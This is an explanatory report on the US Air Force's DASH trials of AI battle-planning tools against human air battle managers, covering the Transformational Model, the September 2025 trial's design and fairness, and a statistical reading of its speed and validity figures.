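# The US Air Force's DASH Trials of AI Tools and Human Battle Planners

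## What air battle managers do and which decisions the Air Force wants to automate

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week trials in which the US Air Force tests AI tools for battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. In January 2026 the Air Force reported that in the third trial, held in September 2025, the best of the AI tools drew up plans for invented battle problems faster and with fewer errors than military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) contrasted this result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning software made subtle mistakes.

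### One target, from detection to order

Air battle managers are officers who direct aircraft, and often ground and naval units, from a radar or data screen. Some fly aboard the E-3, a radar aircraft with a large rotating dome, and others work in control centers on the ground. Capt. Kevin Gahris, a battle manager interviewed for *Air Battle Managers*, compared the job to being an offensive coordinator in American football, who watches from off the field and changes the plan during the game.

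Suppose a reconnaissance drone is circling an island when a truck drives out of a tunnel, and the truck's outline matches an enemy launcher for anti-ship missiles. The battle manager has to identify the truck by comparing the drone's picture with other information, such as a burst of radio traffic from the same valley or the position of the nearest friendly patrol. The manager then has to decide whether to act. The general in charge has issued a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and limits, so that subordinates can act sensibly when no order covers a situation. Here the intent is to keep a strait open for a convoy until dark and to avoid strikes near villages. The launcher's missiles can reach the strait, and in 25 minutes its road will take it into a village.

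Two fighters with suitable bombs are ten minutes away, with enough fuel to attack but not to get home. A destroyer could fire a cruise missile, which would take 20 minutes to arrive. A jamming aircraft could cut the launcher's link to its targeting radar, which would leave the launcher intact but useless for a while. The battle manager chooses the fighters, finds a tanker to meet them on the way out, has the jamming aircraft blind an air defense radar along their route and keeps the drone overhead to track the truck. This proposed plan, which sets out which forces do what and in what order, is called a course of action. Once someone with the authority approves it, the battle manager passes the order by radio, follows the strike and reports whether the launcher has been destroyed. The military calls the whole sequence, from finding a target through striking it to checking the result, a kill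 chain.

Air battle managers often lack the authority to make a decision themselves. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that an air battle manager cannot order an attack by cyber or space forces. In such cases, he says, the manager does the work of a staff officer, preparing the information and putting together the options for the general.

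On a real shift, a battle manager would have to deal with other problems at the same time as the launcher. In *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* (Brown, 2025), Lt. Col. Shahin Namazi, who commands a squadron that trains battle managers, said that data can arrive in one room from across a theater or the whole globe. Maj. Greg Elliott, in the same article, ranked the ability to set the right priorities above every other skill. Current software gives battle managers limited help. In a 2024 notice to software companies, *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week*, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote that people still do almost all of the work of building courses of action, that it takes many of them, and that their software merely presents information. A better display would have shown the launcher more clearly, but the battle manager would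 still have had to find the tanker.

### The Transformational Model

Before asking which parts of this work a machine could take over, the Air Force wrote the work down as a list of decisions. Col. Jonathan Zall and colleagues on the Air Force's headquarters staff began the list in 2022 and called it the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, "decision advantage" being the Pentagon's term for deciding better and faster than an opponent. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model breaks command and control into 52 subfunctions. Each describes one specific choice that somebody makes, along with the information that the choice requires. The subfunctions fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 of them. (The research laboratory's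 notices of 2024 and early 2025 list only three areas, without battle analysis, so the fourth may be a later addition.)

The Air Force developed the model because it was dissatisfied with what companies were offering. Zall and Brig. Gen. Jeff Valenzia, who then led the team, explained in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* that firms had been demonstrating sophisticated software built on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works, which would probably lead commanders to make bad decisions sooner. The Air Force could not easily correct the firms because it had no agreed account of battle management itself. Analysts who watched headquarters staffs in Europe and the Pacific could describe the staffs' work but could not tell whether it was done well. Valenzia called the 13 functions a "black box" that the service had placed in various organizations without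 knowing how the parts interacted. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) described the same problem in engineering diagrams, which tended to show battle management either as a single opaque activity or as a local routine that nobody could scale up.

Zall's team therefore tried to derive the functions from first principles. The research laboratory's 2024 notice lists five assumptions about any battlefield: no two things are in identical states at the same time, forces are unevenly spread, the situation changes, information is incomplete and inaccurate, and missions are complex while resources are short. The laboratory says the 13 subfunctions follow from these assumptions. The assumptions are deliberately general, because the model is supposed to hold regardless of period, geography, organization or doctrine. It is harder to show that they lead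 to exactly these 13 functions, and Valenzia conceded in 2022 that the team still had to prove the model. The functions FedScoop listed that year included parsing orders and plans, helping units coordinate, and improving understanding of the situation.

The model is a functional description, written in a diagram language that systems engineers use. It specifies what a tool must take in and what it must produce, and programmers decide how the tool does this. The model is not an AI, although some press coverage has described it as one, including Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

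Zall argues more broadly that battle management can be studied scientifically. He told Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that there is no mathematical solution for war, but that calling battle management an art tends to end the conversation just where science and technology could contribute. If each decision has defined inputs and outputs, an experimenter can time it, count the errors and compare crews with and without a new tool. This is a good reason to have the model even if some of its 13 boxes turn out to be in the wrong place. In the July 2025 DefenseScoop interview, Zall said he was not sure that the model had yet transformed the Air Force's modernization of command and control, though he thought the experiments had shown that modern computing could feasibly help with battle management.

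### The three decisions in the trials

The 2025 trials covered three of the 13 subfunctions, one at a time. The output of each of the three is the input of the next.

The first task, "perceive actionable entity", is to work out which actions on a battlefield object are possible, desirable and permissible. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) also includes calculating the time window for each action and pointing out where desired effects conflict. The output is a stream of what the laboratory calls battle effects. Each one pairs an object with a change in its state, and includes a time window and any limits that apply, such as the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use their weapons. For the launcher, one effect would be "destroyed, within 25 minutes, not near the village" and another "cut off from its radar until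 dark". An intelligence officer might want a third, "followed back to its depot", which conflicts with the first.

The official definition of this step is wider than deciding whether something should become a target, which is how journalists sometimes describe it. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the action can also be a rescue or a resupply, so a friendly aircraft low on fuel is an actionable entity too. The definition also requires a good deal of judgement. Zall wants machines to do most of the computing and people to keep the moral decisions, but a tool that reports which actions are "desirable" and "permissible" has already done part of the moral weighing. A programmer can store a minimum distance from villages as a number, but would find it much harder to specify how much risk to a village the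 convoy is worth.

"Match effectors" takes one of those effects and looks for effectors that can achieve it. An effector can be a unit, an agency, an aircraft, a weapon or a ready-made package of several. The official notice for the second trial, in the copy on the contracts site BidNet Direct, calls for a ranking of effectors that "can and may" do the job, so they must be authorized as well as capable. The ranking is a partial order, which means that some options can't be ranked against each other. The fighters reach the launcher ten minutes sooner than the cruise missile but put crews at risk, so neither option is better on both counts. A second pair of fighters, farther away and facing the same risk, ranks below the first. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) simplifies this to finding the best available weapon to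 destroy a target. A tool that returned only one "best" weapon would hide the trade-off between time and risk, which a commander would most want to see.

The third trial covered "generate battle courses of action", the step that builds the full plan. The tool starts from a match, such as these fighters to destroy this launcher, and works out what else has to happen for it to succeed. The laboratory defined the product in 2024 as a "web of events" that lets the main effector achieve its effect and leaves every participant in an acceptable position afterwards, which is why the fighters need their tanker. The web may contain several alternative paths, and the tool should estimate the usefulness, cost and risk of each. It then repeats the process for the next-ranked match.

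In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refueling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defenses. Just three weapons, four routes, three tanker times and two jamming plans make 72 combinations, and a crew under pressure will look at only a handful. Software can go through them all, but in its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory expected the tools to produce more courses of action than people could make sense of by hand. It suggested showing them as a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join several points, as when fighters, tanker and jammer all depend on the same few minutes.

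These plans need not involve an attack. Henley also mentions moving aircraft to another base and managing the use of the radio spectrum. More work remains before a finished course of action becomes an order. Breaking Defense noted in January 2026 that generating a course of action is just one of the 13 steps.

### The tools and the person who decides

The Air Force asked companies to build each tool as a microservice, a small program that does one job and plugs into a larger system. It hopes to have a microservice for every subfunction and to be able to replace any one without rebuilding the rest. Zall says they work "behind the glass", mostly out of the battle manager's sight, and supply options to the screens the crew already uses.

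A microservice can use any method that works, from ordinary route-finding software to a language model. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever they receive. A particular risk with them is hallucination, which is output that the model has made up or that has no basis in its data. In a battle plan, this might be a tanker that does not exist or a missile with twice its real range. Henley's report on the third trial defines the term more loosely, as incorrect or irrelevant output. In the same report, Ohlund warned about language models that were not trained on military jargon and acronyms.

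How much is left for the person depends on an arrangement that Ohlund described in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. With a human in the loop, the person takes part in forming the decision, or in Ohlund's words in "creating the decision to make a decision". With a human on the loop, the computer does all the recommending, "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person makes some final decisions. In the first arrangement the battle manager would pick out the launcher, choose to destroy it and let the tool find a tanker. In the second the tool would already have ranked the launcher among forty other objects and attached three plans to it. Both leave the last word with a person, and Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then commander of the unit that hosted the trials, told SIGNAL Media that this would always be so. But if the tool ranks the launcher thirty-ninth,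 the person on the loop may never get to it. (In debates about autonomous weapons, "on the loop" usually means something stronger, a machine that acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Ohlund's usage does not go that far.)

### Who runs the trials

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, the group of Air Force and Space Force officers that wrote the model, leads the trials. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, a battle lab also called Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosts them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas and writes the scenarios. The Air Force Research Laboratory brings in the companies, and its 711th Human Performance Wing collects data on the operators' performance and workload. The results feed into requirements for the DAF Battle Network, the system the Department of the Air Force plans to use to connect its sensors, weapons and logistics. That network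 is the department's part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to link all the services and their allies, which requires hundreds of separately developed systems to exchange data. Tools that do well must still move to classified networks before they can be used in combat, and the organizers say they have planned for this step (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

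The same organizations had already tried a shorter version. From September 9 to 13, 2024, eight industry teams and one military team worked in Las Vegas on the function "generate battle courses of action", which the third DASH trial took up again a year later. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes three days of programming alongside battle managers, then two days of testing by operators. The organizers judged the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, and on whether it could measure the usefulness, cost and risk of a plan. They included completeness because fast, correct software could still overlook good options that were physically possible and tactically sound, which Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time, did not want.

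Cannon said that by the end of the week some teams had a microservice that made the decision for the human. The first analysis suggested results beyond human ability, but Henley's account includes no figures, and Cannon said the team did not yet have good enough data for "any final assertions". The first DASH trial followed in April 2025. It gave teams twice as much time and covered a different function, "perceive actionable entity", which comes at the start of the chain.

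## How the fall 2025 trial was run and whether it was fair to both sides

In September 2025, the Air Force returned to the function "generate battle courses of action" in DASH 3, a two-week trial at the Howard Hughes Operations Center in downtown Las Vegas. The center, an unclassified building away from the air base, began as a software factory. Henley's official article on the trial came out on January 5, 2026.

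SIGNAL Media places DASH 3 in December, which must be a mistake. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a captioned photograph, shows airmen and company staff testing software at the trial on September 24, and a second U.S. Air Force photograph from the same day shows them watching the data come in. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* (2026) also puts the last trial of the year in September. SIGNAL Media also dates DASH 2 to September, although the U.S. Department of War has a photograph of it from July 29.

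### Teams and operators

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked companies for proposals on July 11 and closed the call on August 8. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that his staff and the laboratory read many proposals and chose the companies that seemed to understand the problem best. Six companies took part. The Air Force has not named them, so outsiders can't look up what they had built before or whether any had been at the shorter sprint on the same function in September 2024.

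A seventh team, from the battle lab and the ABMS team, combined airmen, the lab's own programmers and some operators. A separate group of software developers helped run the trial. The lab was therefore host, scenario writer and contestant. This would matter more if its own tool had come first, but Ohlund credits the best result to a company.

Before the trial, Ohlund's staff held several teaching sessions for the companies on the Transformational Model, its requirements and the outputs the organizers expected. Each company could decide how its tool got from the inputs to those outputs.

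The operators came from the US Air Force, the Royal Canadian Air Force and Britain's Royal Air Force. Ohlund said the organizers rotated people of various ranks, both junior and senior, through the trial. They included an enlisted airman with two years of training and First Lt. Ashley Nguyen of the 964th Airborne Air Control Squadron. Henley does not give the number of operators or the share of senior ones. These figures matter because two or three beginners could lower the average of a small group considerably.

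The trial was supposed to answer questions about people and software working together. In its July notice, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked how fast the human-machine team could decide, how many errors it made, how many "decision opportunities" it recognized or missed, and how confident the operator was in the result. Finney, who commanded the battle lab, told SIGNAL Media that a new capability has to be measured against something, and that the lab sets a baseline from what it can already do. The Air Force later published a simpler comparison between the software's recommendations and plans people made by traditional methods.

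Operators also worked with the tools. Nguyen told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation to build on. The published comparison has no separate figure for plans that operators finished from these drafts.

### The four kinds of problem

Breaking Defense lists four kinds of problem, some of them standard Air Force tasks and others more obscure. The standard tasks include planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft whose home base has been damaged. To reroute aircraft, the planner has to find other airfields with long enough runways, available parking and the right type of fuel, and get the aircraft there before they run out of fuel.

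The obscure problems were to gather intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal and to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The source of the signal is unknown at first, so a good plan brings the right sensors close enough to identify it. Henley also gives space and cyber problems as examples of what a course of action may have to address.

The drifting ship illustrates what a plan must contain. The Air Force has not released the scenario, so the details and numbers in this example are invented.

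Suppose a frigate has lost its engines 115 nautical miles from an enemy coast. The current is carrying it toward the coast at two knots, and a missile battery there can hit ships within 100 nautical miles. The frigate will drift into range in seven and a half hours, and a tug can have it in tow in seven. Enemy aircraft could attack before then, so the commander wants fighters overhead the whole time.

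Two fighters already on patrol have enough fuel to cover the first hour. The nearest base with more of them is 400 nautical miles away, a 50-minute flight each way at 480 knots. These fighters can stay in the air for three hours, so each pair gets 80 minutes over the frigate, and covering the remaining six hours would take five pairs. If each pair refuels once from a tanker and gains another 100 minutes, two pairs are enough. The first pair has to take off within ten minutes. The tanker has to be in place before that pair runs low, two hours and 20 minutes after the start, and it must still have fuel to give when the second pair runs low three hours later. The fighters in a pair refuel in turn, so for a while only one of them is guarding the frigate.

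The planner next has to choose a route. The straight line from the fighters' base to the frigate passes an island with air defense missiles. Flying around it adds ten minutes in each direction, so each pair loses 20 minutes over the ship and the frigate goes without cover for a total of 40 minutes. The planner could add a third pair or a second refueling, or keep the fighters on the straight route and have another aircraft jam the island's radar. The jamming aircraft would need its own route and fuel, and would have to reach the island when the fighters do.

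A destroyer escorting a convoy 100 nautical miles away could also protect the frigate, but it would take four hours to arrive at 25 knots. One pair of fighters, refueling once, could guard the frigate until then. This plan uses half as many fighters from the base but leaves the convoy without its escort for the rest of the day. An operator who has only directed aircraft might not think of the destroyer, and the laboratory wanted to count such missed opportunities.

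A finished plan for the frigate would set out both options, with their drawbacks and risks, and where each aircraft and ship ends up afterwards. Ohlund told Henley that the tools in DASH 3 took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and "force packaging", which means choosing which aircraft and other units go together. The arithmetic in the example is simple, but a ten-minute change in one part of the plan can make another part unworkable, and a person has to notice when that happens.

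### Unfamiliar problems and a short deadline

In a follow-up interview with Breaking Defense, Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The official article does not discuss them.

The organizers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space, cyberspace and the radio spectrum. The airman with two years of training had no experience of electronic warfare, which covers jamming and protection against it. This clearly put the operators at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense points out that the software had no staff college education or years of joint operations experience either, so the material was new to both sides. The choice of problems also had a practical reason, since battle managers on the planned all-service network will have to include ships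 and satellites in their plans.

The reply holds better for the scenario than for the task. The companies had known since July that their software would have to build courses of action, and they had attended teaching sessions on the expected outputs. The Air Force Research Laboratory promised bidders details of the experiment along with its July notice. It had made the same promise for the 2024 sprint, and those details included scenario planning materials. If the companies got something similar in 2025, they may have had weeks to study it. Eight industry teams had already worked on this function in 2024, the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing reported at the time, so some of the software may have been a year old or more.

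The short schedule also counted against the software, because two weeks is very little time to fit a program to a new problem and test it. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools were "not perfect" and called the results of those two weeks proofs of concept. Operators at the trials told Frost's colleagues that they would love to have the tools tomorrow, but Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use. A battle manager with ten years of experience, by contrast, is already trained. Both sides had some advantage in preparation, and it is hard to say whose was larger.

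Two of the four kinds of problem were standard Air Force tasks. Unfamiliarity explains a lot of the operators' trouble if they did much better on the airstrike than on the drifting ship, but probably explains little if they did equally badly on both. The official article gives only overall figures, not results for each kind of problem.

The operators also had a one-hour limit, and the organizers deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund wanted them to feel that they had to produce a plan immediately, and did not want them "just sitting there waiting to solve a problem". People typically took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, so an hour would not have been especially short for a single problem. Much of the pressure probably came from having several problems to solve, or from the staff hurrying them.

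Stress makes people forget things and settle for the first plan that seems to work, but it doesn't affect a program this way. Ohlund answers that real battle managers are under stress too. This is a good answer as far as the people are concerned, because testing them in a quiet room with unlimited time would have made them look better than they are on the job.

Battle also creates problems for software, because network links fail, reports arrive late, and sensors give conflicting positions for the same ship. One of the Transformational Model's five assumptions is that battlefield information is incomplete and inaccurate. The published accounts describe how the organizers put the operators under pressure, but mention nothing similar for the software, such as a missing spreadsheet or a false report. If the tools had complete and consistent data throughout, the trial recreated battle conditions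 mainly for the operators.

### The briefing and the unclassified data

Both sides received the same briefing package before the trial, which Ohlund said was "probably about 20 pages". It ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, including each one's probability of success against a given target. According to Breaking Defense, the amount of new information often overwhelmed the operators, who forgot or misremembered parts of it while planning. The best tools retained all of the information.

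Forgetting one small detail can ruin a plan. In the frigate example, an operator might remember that the fighters can fly for three hours but forget that this includes travel time. The operator would then send two pairs without a tanker, leaving the frigate unprotected for more than three of the six hours.

Giving everyone the same 20 pages sounds fair, and software would also have the advantage of perfect recall in a war. It is less clear how much of that advantage requires AI. The published accounts do not mention whether the operators could keep the documents open while they planned. If they could not, the trial was partly a memory test, and a printed table of ranges and flying times might have improved their plans considerably. If they could, the difficulty was finding the right number quickly, and an ordinary search program would help with that. A table or search program would have removed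 some of the errors, though it would not have built a plan.

The package also helped the software by giving it a defined set of facts that people had checked. Breaking Defense notes that telling a language model to base its answers on such facts is a well-established way to reduce hallucinations. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. In an operation, somebody would first have to assemble such a package and keep it up to date.

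The data in the spreadsheets were unclassified approximations. The operators normally work on secret command-and-control networks that hold the real performance figures of weapons, which are also secret. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organizers used substitutes. This put the operators at a disadvantage, because they faced unfamiliar systems as well as unfamiliar problems. Their experience may even have hindered them at times, since an operator who knows the real range of a missile would have to ignore it and use the number in the spreadsheet.

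There were strong practical reasons to use the substitutes. Without them, the six companies could not have joined on this schedule, and Finney told Henley that the low classification was intended to let allies take part. The substitute data was new to the software too, but only the operators had to work without knowledge they use every day. On a classified network, the operators could use that knowledge again. The tools would have access to better figures, but also to a much larger and less orderly collection of data than a 20-page package.

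### The leading company's preparation

The tool with the best score, 97% valid plans, had a lot of human help. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives".

Normalizing data means putting it all into one consistent form. One spreadsheet might give a missile's range in kilometers and another in nautical miles, or the same jammer might appear under two names. A person would probably notice, but a program can easily count the jammer twice, or read 180 kilometers as 180 nautical miles and nearly double the missile's range. Translating the narratives means turning ordinary sentences into something a program can check. "Keep the strait open until dark", an invented example, has to become an area on the map, a time of day and a definition of "open".

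This preparation favored the software. Ohlund says the tools could produce plans in under a minute, but that presumably leaves out the hours the company's staff spent on the spreadsheets. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley reports how many hours they spent. The operators also spent time reading the briefing, but they seem to have worked from the package as the organizers issued it. Giving a second group of operators the company's tidied version would show how much the preparation helped.

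One can reply that preparation is a normal part of using software and soon proves worthwhile, because once the data are in order, the program can use them for hundreds of plans. Military staffs also do a lot of work before a battle so that they can decide quickly during it, which is not usually considered unfair.

The reply is convincing for data that stay the same, such as the top speed of a tanker, but much of what goes into a battle plan changes. The commander's intent may be different tomorrow, and the list of available aircraft may change within the hour. Somebody or something would have to normalize and translate the new data each time while the battle managers waited. The Air Force is still working on this. Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*, reported in July 2026 that Ohlund was looking for companies to help the service use AI to label its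 data better.

Translation also requires deciding what the commander meant, such as what distance counts as "near" a village. In DASH 3 the company's developers did the translating, so they may have settled some of these questions before any battle manager saw a plan. This does no harm in an invented problem, but in a real operation a commander would want to know what distance the software used and who chose it.

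All six companies had the same briefing, but it is not public how thoroughly the other five prepared it. The leading tool may have won because it had a better planning method or because its developers prepared the spreadsheets more carefully. The difference affects what the Air Force should buy, because a better method would come with the software, while the service would have to pay for careful preparation again with every new set of data.

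### Weather

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organizers added it through white carding, a wargaming method in which the staff running an exercise tell the participants that something has happened. Henley gives closed airfields and delays as examples. In the frigate problem, the staff might announce that fog will close the fighters' base between the fourth and the sixth hour. The first pair is due to land there after four hours and 50 minutes, so the planner would have to find it another airfield or more fuel.

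Officials gave different accounts of how important weather was in DASH 3. Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus" and that the Air Force was committed to building weather data into later models. According to SIGNAL Media, Finney called it a key focus. Finney said that the Air Force plans to spread its aircraft over many small bases in the Indo-Pacific, where distances are long and the weather varies from place to place. Crews have to discuss such problems and find a way around them, Finney said, and weather might be hard to write code for.

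The two accounts are compatible if weather was an important complication for the crews but was not part of the data the software took in. It is then hard to tell from the published accounts which side the cards favored. A person who hears that an airfield has closed understands at once what this means, whereas a program needs somebody to enter the closure in the right form. But if the evaluators scored the software's plans without regard to the cards, the tools avoided a difficulty the crews faced.

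White cards also make weather easier to plan for than it really is, for both people and software, because the planner knows exactly what will happen, such as a base closing for two hours. With a real forecast, the planner might know only that there is a 40% chance of fog at some time in the afternoon, and would have to decide whether to send a second tanker just in case.

### Two different comparisons

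Whether DASH 3 was fair depends on what one wants to learn from it. If the question is whether software can make better plans than people who face unfamiliar problems under pressure, then the unfamiliar problems and the stress belong in the trial. This question is important to the Air Force because in the early days of a large war most people would be doing something they had never done before. DASH 3 offers real evidence on it, though the best tool had carefully prepared data and the operators, as far as is known, did not.

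A commander thinking of handing a planning job to software also needs to know whether the software is better than experienced specialists at their everyday work. For tanker planning, a test would compare the software with people who have planned refueling for years. They would use their own classified system and real fuel figures, and could phone a colleague when unsure. The operators in DASH 3 had a different job, different systems and 20 pages of new reading.

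The airstrike and damaged-base tasks come closest to such a test because they are standard tasks. But the operators still had to use substitute systems and data, so they may well have done worse than they would at their own desks. The published accounts don't show how large any difference was.

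## What the fall 2025 trial found and what its figures mean

According to Henley, the operators in DASH 3 typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, the Air Force's label for plans its evaluators judged usable. Ohlund said in the same article that the AI tools could produce plans in under one minute and that their recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best tool scored 97% on the evaluators' measure, which rates the quality of plans rather than the speed of producing them.

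Henley called these figures initial results, and the Air Force does not appear to have published final ones since. The gap in quality is very large. Only 3% of the best tool's plans were invalid, compared with 52% of the operators' plans.

### How much time the tools saved

Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 114 seconds. A tool that finishes in under one minute has cut the time by more than 94.7%, so the two official statements can't describe the same case. The mismatch is odder because "up to" normally introduces the largest saving.

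"90% faster" must mean 90% less time, not 1.9 times the speed. A tool with 1.9 times the operators' speed would need ten minutes for a job that took them 19, which does not fit Ohlund's "under one minute" or the "tens of seconds" that Henley mentions.

| If people take 19 minutes and the tool | Tool's time | Time saved | Speed relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| has 1.9 times their speed | 10 minutes | 47% | 1.9 times |
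| needs 90% less time | 1.9 minutes | 90% | 10 times |
| needs one minute | 1 minute | 94.7% | 19 times |
| needs 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 97.4% | 38 times |

Both official statements could still be true if they are based on different measurements. The 90% figure might include the time a person spent looking at the result. If the tool took 50 seconds, the person would have had 64 seconds to read the plan and accept it.

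Another possibility is that the 19 minutes covered several plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that human staff in DASH 2 took about 16 minutes to produce three plans. If the operators in DASH 3 also wrote three plans in their 19 minutes, each took six minutes and 20 seconds on average. A tool that wrote one plan in 38 seconds would then have been 90% faster and finished in under a minute. This fits all the official statements, but the Air Force has not explained what the 19 minutes covered.

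In a real operation, the difference between one minute and two would seldom matter. In the earlier example, the truck with the missile launcher would reach a village in 25 minutes and the fighters needed ten minutes to get to it, which left 15 minutes for planning. A battle manager who took 19 minutes would be too late, while a tool that took 1.9 minutes would leave plenty of time. Even the more modest official figure is a big improvement, provided a person does not need another 15 minutes to check the plan.

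### How many plans, and for which problems

The scores are the percentage of plans that were valid, which can differ a lot from the percentage of problems solved. Suppose a tool writes 97 valid versions of an airstrike and three plans for the drifting ship that all leave it undefended. The tool scores 97% but has no usable plan for one of its two problems. An operator who writes one good and one bad plan for each problem scores only 50% but has a usable plan for both. Software can produce variations on a plan with almost no effort, so the evaluators would have needed a rule about how many versions to count, but the Air Force has not published one.

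It has not published the number of plans either. If each plan simply passed or failed, a score that rounds to 97% requires at least 29 plans (28 valid out of 29), and the operators' 48% requires at least 21.

A hypothetical example shows why the number matters. Suppose that 29 of the best tool's 30 plans were valid. The tool may have been a little lucky or unlucky with those 30, so its score on a much longer test could be different. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to estimate the range of success rates that fit such a result. For a score *p* on *n* plans, the 95% interval is

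(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With 29 of 30 plans valid, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's true success rate is about 83% to 99%. That range runs from failing on about one plan in six to failing on about one in a hundred. If 290 of 300 plans were valid, the interval would narrow to about 94% to 98%.

However, the small number of plans would not explain the gap between the tool and the operators. If 12 of 25 human plans were valid, the interval for people would run from about 30% to 67%, still well below the tool's. This calculation assumes that each plan is an independent test, but an operator who misremembers a missile's range may spoil several plans with the same mistake, and so may a tool that misreads a spreadsheet. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than these intervals show, and it would be largest if a few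 operators wrote most of the human plans.

### How the evaluators judged a plan

"Viable" presumably means forces could physically carry out the plan, and "tactically valid" presumably means the plan makes military sense. The Air Force has not released the scoring rules, the evaluators' names or definitions of the two terms.

Strict and lenient rules could give quite different results. In the frigate example, an operator in a hurry might write that the fighters will refuel from the tanker but not give a time or place. A lenient evaluator would pass this plan because the crews could settle the details by radio, while a strict one would fail it. Software that has to fill in every field of a form will always give a time and place, even if they are poor choices. Under strict rules, some of the 52% of operators' plans that failed may have been incomplete rather than bad ideas.

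A pass-or-fail score also does not measure differences between valid plans. The frigate's commander could protect it with two pairs of fighters, or with one pair and a destroyer taken from a convoy. Both plans might be valid, but a commander would care a great deal about which was chosen. The Air Force Research Laboratory had wanted the 2024 sprint to measure a plan's utility, cost and risk. The public results of DASH 3 include no such measurements, so they do not show whether the tool's valid plans were better or worse than the operators'.

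It would also help to know whether the evaluators could tell which plans came from machines. Researchers usually hide this from judges because expectations affect judgement. The bias could have gone either way, since an evaluator who works on the program may want the software to succeed, while a veteran battle manager may look harder for faults in a machine's plan. The organizers could have had someone copy all the plans into the same format, but they have not reported doing so. The possible bias deserves some attention because the organizers had also entered a tool of their own.

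The answers to these questions would normally be in a technical report. No such report on DASH 3 appears to be public, although one may well exist. For the 2024 sprint, the laboratory promised to share results with participants and with "internal (government) stakeholders". The U.S. Air Force wrote a report on an earlier experiment that applied automation to the "match effectors" decision. It attached that report, dated February 13, to a public notice in March 2024, but as a controlled document that companies could read only through a special procedure.

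The Air Force has a reason for such restrictions, since detailed scoring rules could show an opponent what American planners look for. But DASH 3 used invented problems and unclassified data, so publishing at least the number of plans and each tool's score would probably reveal little. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models do operational planning, used the same kind of material and was able to publish its scenario packets, scoring rubrics and code, briefs and verdicts.

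### The best score among seven teams

The 97% figure is for one company's tool. The Air Force has not published an average or a range for the seven teams' tools. Breaking Defense reported that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people did, which could mean that all seven beat the operators or that only one did.

Some later coverage lost the distinction. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, credited "AI systems" in general with 97% viability and tactical validity, and dropped the words "up to" before the 90%. A reader of that article would expect any of the tools to get nearly every plan right. But the U.S. Department of War reported that one algorithm's recommendations in DASH 2 were only 70% valid before a possible adjustment.

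Reporting only the top score also tends to exaggerate how good the top tool is, because the winner of a contest is usually both good and lucky. In a second hypothetical example, seven equally good tools each write 20 plans, and each plan has an 85% chance of being valid. Each tool has a 3.9% chance of getting all 20 right and a 13.7% chance of getting exactly 19 right, or about a 17.6% chance of getting at least 19 right. The chance that all seven tools fall short of 19 is 0.824 to the seventh power, or about 26%. At least one tool therefore has about a 74% chance of scoring 95% or more, even though every tool's underlying rate is only 85%.

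The organizers could correct for this by giving the winner a fresh set of problems. In the example, its score would probably fall to about 17 out of 20. The Air Force has not reported retesting the winner of DASH 3 in this way.

This kind of luck cannot account for the whole result. If all seven tools had been only as reliable as the operators, at 48%, the chance that one of them would get 29 out of 30 plans right would be less than one in ten million. The winner's developers had also put all the briefing data into a consistent form, which is a reason to think their tool really was better than some of the others. Choosing the top score most likely turned a true rate of perhaps 90% into a reported 97%, and 90% would still be far above the operators' 48% in this trial.

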